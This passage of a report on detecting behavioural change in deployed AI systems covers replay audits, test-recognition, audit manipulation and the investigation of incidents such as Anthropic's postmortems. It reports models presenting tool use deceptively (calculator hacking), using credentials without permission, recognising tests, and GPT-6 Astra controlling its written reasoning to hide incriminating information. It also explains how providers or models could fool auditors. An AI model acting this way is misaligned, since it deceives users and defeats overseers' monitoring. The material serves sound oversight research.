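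The forecasts and the real rates both depend on the same kind of grader, and the researchers did not correct for its errors. A false-flag rate of 5 in 100,000 would account for every reported case of extremism. These false flags would also raise both the forecast and the real rate, making the two look more similar than they should. The study is therefore better evidence of how well a simulation predicts a grader's results than of how often the behavior occurs.

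### New behavior and the lowest measurable rate

The last behavior in the table, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The researchers found that their automatic audit of replayed conversations would have revealed the behavior before GPT-5.1's release. The audit could find it even if the older model's replies did not contain it, because the new model produced it when answering the same users. This finding was retrospective and concerned one fairly common behavior, so it is weak evidence of how many rarer ones the audit would miss.

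OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. An unknown behavior must be more common than that to be found reliably. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed they would notice any new type of behavior that occurred at least ten times in their audit of about 700,000 real conversations. A behavior with a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average in a sample that size, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing even once in a million. Risk-weighted samples and rare-event simulation might make rarer failures detectable, but only if something about the replayed conversations leads toward the failure.

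### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because an unreleased model with access to live systems could delete files or send data during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 was shown each simulated run alongside the real one and tried to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different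 judge might still find differences.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of the method. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehavior, such as using a credential without permission, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. If the models were equally prone to such flags, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 comparisons. The judge chose Astra's simulated runs as the real ones 42.6% of the time, so it could still often tell them apart from real runs.

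### Audits that a provider can recognize

An audit measures real use only if the system treats the auditor like everyone else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. This made the library look cleaner, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks of its ads.

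A company could similarly serve a certified model to the auditor and another to its customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) analyzes this situation and notes that manipulation is easier when the company receives all the auditor's requests at once. Miao and colleagues assume that a reseller may inspect incoming requests and send the suspicious ones to the model it advertises. A sequential audit like Richter and colleagues' would not help, because its guarantee covers only the outputs the auditor receives.

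Sometimes very little falsification is enough. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a system approves people from two groups, with 200 requests from each. Changing two of the 400 answers hides a disparity of one percentage point. If the auditor secretly knows the true answers to $k$ of the $n$ requests and the provider falsifies $m$, the chance of catching it is approximately

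$$1 - \left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

If the auditor knows 20 of the correct answers, the chance of catching the provider is about 10% when it falsifies two answers and 88% when it falsifies 40. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose having the provider answer a much larger set of requests, from which the auditor retrieves a secret subset by a cryptographic method. The provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will retrieve, so it has to falsify many more. The method requires the provider's cooperation, which a regulator could demand but an ordinary customer could not.

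Without that cooperation, an auditor can send ordinary-looking requests through ordinary accounts, one at a time. They can also use a two-sample test to compare these answers with those from the official audit. A significant difference would suggest that the provider treats the auditor differently, though the two forms of access might have different settings for innocent reasons.

Auditing at unpredictable times prevents a provider from preparing, but catching a short deviation takes many checks. If a provider uses another model for two weeks of the year, checks on 10 random days have about a 32% chance of including at least one day in that period. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 77 checks.

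### Tests that a model can recognize

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, even if the provider is honest. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Their AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did best. The study measured only whether models can recognize a test when asked, so it doesn't show whether they think about this unprompted or act on it.

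Replayed conversations remove many of the clues. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations in the same way, and separately checked how often its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment:

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
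| Coding benchmark (SWE-Bench) | 100% | 0% |

The classifier seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. But these replays were an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate model normally continues conversations another model wrote. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in whether other models took it for a test. Regenerating up to the last nine messages did not remove this effect.

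The results for agents are less reassuring. In the replayed coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that the last figure is not directly comparable because several models produced the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. But this check relies on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information.

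Some tests can't be made to look like ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. The task alone could therefore give a model evidence that it is being tested, however realistic the surroundings.

### Privacy, old conversations and the auditor's access

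Real conversations contain private information, so Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details automatically. Their main study also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect customers but leave gaps in the audit. The sample would never include a trigger that appears only in invoices a business sends to its agent. If the trigger is a supplier's name, removing names could delete it.

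Old conversations may not resemble current use. To measure how much this matters, the researchers used recent models to replay 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times as large for behaviors connected with agents and tools as for other behaviors, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. A backdoor that depends on the year, like SilentCall's, also may not activate if a replayed conversation keeps its original date.

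Outside auditors usually have neither the private conversations nor the model's full reasoning. When the grader could not see the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior on WildChat rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant. Public data can also reveal new behavior. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in real use. Outside audits of ordinary chat are therefore feasible but imprecise. A business that runs its own agent is better placed, because it can replay its recent records with each new version if it simulates the payments.

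## Investigating an alarm

An alarm shows that something may have changed, but not what. The cause could be an unlucky sample, a new version of the judge, a different mix of requests or a real change in the system. An operator can check these possibilities in order:

1. Repeat the test on fresh samples.
2. Check the measuring instrument, including any judge model.
3. Separate a change in users' requests from a change in the system.
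4. Find the affected prompts, tools, servers or users.
5. Judge the harm and choose a response.

The exception is a severe act, such as sending the company's passwords to an outside address. In that case the operator should stop the agent first and investigate afterward.

### Repeating the test and checking the instrument

In the earlier example of 1,000 checks, about 8 alarms were correct and 50 were false. If the operator repeats those tests on independent samples, about 6 of the correct alarms will recur and only 2 or 3 of the false ones, so the share of correct alarms rises from 14% to about 72%. About 3% of the alarms that don't recur will reflect a real change, and a larger repeat sample would lower that figure. A repeat test can also miss a fault that has ended or that occurs only at busy hours, so the operator should save the outputs and logs from the time of the alarm.

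The operator should analyze the new samples separately from the one that raised the alarm. That sample is more likely than others to be extreme by chance, so pooling it with the new ones would exaggerate the change. An unusual baseline can also make the same false alarm recur, so it is worth resampling the old version too if it is still available.

The next step is to check whether the measuring tool has changed. Suppose a judge model flagged 2% of outputs in June and 5% in October. The operator can rescore the saved June outputs with the current judge. If it now flags 5% of them, the judge has probably changed. If it still flags 2%, the outputs have changed, though perhaps only in length or style, so people should read some flagged outputs from both months.

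A change in what is displayed or logged can likewise be mistaken for a change in the model's behavior. Boris Cherny, who works on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, explained in a Hacker News post that one update hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself. Anyone measuring the amount of visible reasoning would have seen a sharp fall.

### Changes in the mix of requests

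An overall rate can rise even if the system treats every kind of request exactly as before. In this example, the invoice agent skips confirmation more often for foreign invoices, and the share of foreign invoices grows:

| Invoices | Share before | Skip rate before | Share after | Skip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 90% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Foreign | 10% | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 1.4% | 100% | 2.6% |

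The operator can split any change in the overall rate into two parts. With $w_g$ and $w'_g$ for the share of group $g$ before and after, and $p_g$ and $p'_g$ for its skip rates,

$$p' - p = \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,p_g + \sum_g w'_g\,(p'_g - p_g)$$

The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of new behavior within the groups. In the table, the new mix accounts for the whole increase of 1.2 percentage points.

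The two parts can also cancel out. If the share of foreign invoices later returned to 10% while the skip rates rose to 2% for domestic and 8% for foreign invoices, the overall rate would stay at 2.6%. An operator who watched only that rate would miss that both groups had gotten worse.

The result depends on how the groups are chosen, because the mix of requests can also change within a group. For example, foreign invoices might now come mostly from new suppliers. Running the probe set again avoids this problem, but only for the kinds of requests it contains. If the old version is still available, the operator can also replay recent invoices through both versions.

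The agent is now making more unconfirmed payments, even when a change in the mix of invoices explains the whole increase. The operator may therefore need to fix how the agent handles foreign invoices, even though the agent has not changed.

### Comparing outcomes on fixed requests

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple before-and-after measure, which is the share of fixed requests whose type of outcome changed. For the invoice agent, the types might be asking for confirmation, paying without asking and refusing to pay. With $g_0(x)$ for the old version's outcome on request $x$ and $g_1(x)$ for the new version's,

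$$D_{01} = P\left(g_0(x) \ne g_1(x)\right)$$

This works well if each version always treats a given request the same way. Most agents vary, so two runs of an unchanged agent will also disagree sometimes. To correct for this, the operator can run each version at least twice on every request and subtract the average disagreement of each version with itself:

$$E = D_{01} - \frac{D_{00} + D_{11}}{2}$$

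Suppose that, for one request, the old agent asks for confirmation 90% of the time and the new one 70% of the time, and that both otherwise pay without asking. A run of the old agent and a run of the new one disagree 34% of the time, but most of that is ordinary variation within each agent. Two runs of the old agent disagree 18% of the time and two runs of the new one 42%, an average of 30%, so the excess is only 4 percentage points. Subtracting only the old agent's disagreement would be a mistake, because it would give 16 points here but −8 if the two agents were swapped, even though the change would be equally large.

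For a single request, this excess is half the squared MMD with the exact-match kernel, so it is zero only if every type of outcome is as likely as before. The operator can test it by shuffling labels within each request. An average excess of 3 points over 200 requests could mean that the outcomes of 6 requests changed completely, or that the usual outcome fell from 90% to 70% of runs on 150 requests. Running the suspicious requests several more times will show which happened.

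Abbas and colleagues note that a changed outcome may be an improvement, and that the measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. The measure also counts a switch from asking to paying the same as a switch from paying to asking, so the operator should tally each direction separately.

### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a case in which diagnosis was unusually difficult, because three faults in the company's serving systems overlapped:

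| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from August 5; first fix September 4 | Worse answers |
| Wrong configuration on servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler error in the selection of tokens | Haiku 3.5, from late August to September 4; probably some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most likely token sometimes dropped out |

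Anthropic gives the share of requests affected only for the routing fault. For more than three weeks, the fault misrouted about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server ("sticky" routing), so some users had a much worse experience than others.

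Anthropic's evaluations did not show the degradation that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and still completes the task. Averaging over mostly unaffected requests probably also hid the degradation. Suppose Sonnet 4 passed 80% of benchmark tasks normally and 60% when misrouted. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average pass rate would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 984,000 tasks per sample. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, about 2,600 tasks per sample would be enough. If every request tested were misrouted, about 80 would be enough. An evaluation that did not use the same routing as customers could miss the fault at any sample size.

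User reports conflicted because the faults affected only some people. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. In early August, the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. When they surged on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Detailed reports still helped to isolate the faults, according to Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

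The compiler error was difficult to reproduce because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until August, when Anthropic, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround.

Afterward, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the approximate method of selecting tokens with an exact one and added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters. That check works on single outputs, but misrouting only made answers worse, so detecting it is more likely to require comparing many outputs.

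InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who noted that unit tests, which check that a small piece of code gives the right result, seemed to be missing. A unit test could catch a compiler error with much less computation than a statistical evaluation, if the test uses a batch size and configuration that cause the error.

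### Testing by route, region, client and time

Comparing groups of requests can reveal a fault that an overall average hides. But some group will always look worst, even when nothing is wrong. With 5 server routes, 4 regions, 3 client programs and 7 days, there are 420 combinations. Testing each one at a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce about 21 false alarms in an unchanged system.

A safer approach is to test each route, region, client and day separately first, which takes 19 tests, each with a threshold of about 0.26%. The operator can then explore combinations, but should treat any pattern as a guess to check on new data. The best check is to send the same probe set through the suspected route and another route at the same time, so that a difference can't come from the requests or the date. Each probe should start a new session, because with sticky routing, a hundred messages in one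 session may all reach the same server.

A log of recent changes helps investigators choose which dates to test, but at a company that changes something every day, some change will precede almost any alarm. Undoing the suspected change for a random half of sessions gives much stronger evidence. If the problem disappears only in that half, the change caused it. If it only shrinks, there may be another fault, as there was at Anthropic.

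When the alarm comes from a single bad run, that run may contain a trigger that random testing would almost never produce. The operator can replay the run in a simulated environment, with the same date, account and documents, and check that the misbehavior recurs. Removing one feature at a time shows which ones the misbehavior depends on. This also works for a trigger that requires several conditions at once, because removing any of them stops the misbehavior. Testing 20 features takes only 20 variations, each repeated a few times if the agent behaves inconsistently.

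### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a second postmortem, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Again there were three overlapping causes:

| Dates | Change |
|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium |
| March 26 to April 10 | In sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a bug discarded earlier reasoning at every turn |
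| April 16 to 20 | A new instruction limited the length of Claude's messages |

The pattern resembled the one in 2025. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic's evaluations and its employees' use of the product did not reproduce the problems at first.

The causes were different, though. In 2025, faults in the servers affected anyone whose requests reached them. In 2026, the changes were in Claude Code and two related products, and Anthropic's API, through which other software reaches the models, was unaffected. A test that sent prompts directly to the API would have missed them. None of the six causes changed a model's weights, so confirming the model's identity would not have ruled them out. Altered instructions have also caused trouble at xAI, where Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in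 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of the chatbot Grok.

The lost reasoning had an accidental trigger, an hour's pause, which a probe set of short new sessions would never have included, however often the tester ran it. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive but passed code reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments, one on internal servers and one that changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It now plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as customers, and an outside tester should use that version too.

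The other two changes were deliberate. Internal tests had shown that medium effort made Claude slightly less capable but much faster, and Anthropic told users about the new default. It reversed the decision because users preferred better answers. A significance test could not have settled that choice, because it depended on how much users valued speed.

The limit on message length had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no sample size, so the drop is hard to assess, but chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed it. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

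Not every investigation finds causes this clear. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's team found no large fault that would explain a consistent decline in its coding agent, Codex. The team blamed a combination of gradual shifts in behavior and smaller problems.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on the possible harm, the strength of the evidence and how easily the operator can reverse the decision:

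| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The difference does not recur, and there is no sign of serious harm | Keep observing, with larger samples |
| The difference recurs, but its consequences are unclear | Run a full evaluation |
| The difference recurs and is harmful, and an earlier version is sound | Roll back |
| Somebody has confirmed a severe act that could happen again | Suspend the agent, or the tool it used, immediately |
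| The difference recurs but is harmless | Collect a new baseline and keep the old one |

An easy, reversible step needs less evidence. In 2025, Anthropic undid, for Sonnet 4, the change behind the compiler error as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the error in that model. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend a two-stage response for disruptive or irreversible steps, so that a single result above the threshold does not trigger them.

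For ordinary harms, the operator can compare costs. Suppose the invoice agent handles 100 invoices a day and its skip rate has risen from 1% to 3%, or two more unconfirmed payments a day. If 1% of such payments are wrong and each mistake costs $5,000, the expected loss is $100 a day. If rolling back would cost $300 a day in extra manual work, it makes sense to keep the new version running during a week's evaluation. Abbas and colleagues argue that such calculations should include harm to everyone affected, not only the operator's losses.

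They exclude severe harms from these sums and set a maximum probability for each instead. These limits should apply to every affected group of users, because a system can meet a limit on average but exceed it for one group. Suppose the limit for leaking passwords is one in a million runs, and the operator confirms one leak in 10,000 runs. An agent that met the limit would have at most a 1% chance of producing at least one leak in that many runs, so the leak is strong evidence that the agent exceeds the limit, even though a comparison with a clean baseline of the same size would show no significant difference.

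The operator should act once the logs confirm that the leak happened and that nobody had authorized it, without waiting for that calculation. Until the operator knows the cause, suspending the agent is safer than rolling it back, because the previous version may contain the same backdoor and not have met the trigger. Other agents may also have relied on the suspended agent's work. In a simulation of 17 agents by Narayanan and Nagaraj, one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it, directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept running.

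At the other extreme, a highly significant difference may be harmless. If a provider changes its hardware and the invoice agent's wording shifts slightly, comparisons with the old baseline will keep raising alarms. Once a full evaluation has found no harm, the operator can adopt a new baseline for the text but keep the original one for skipped confirmations.
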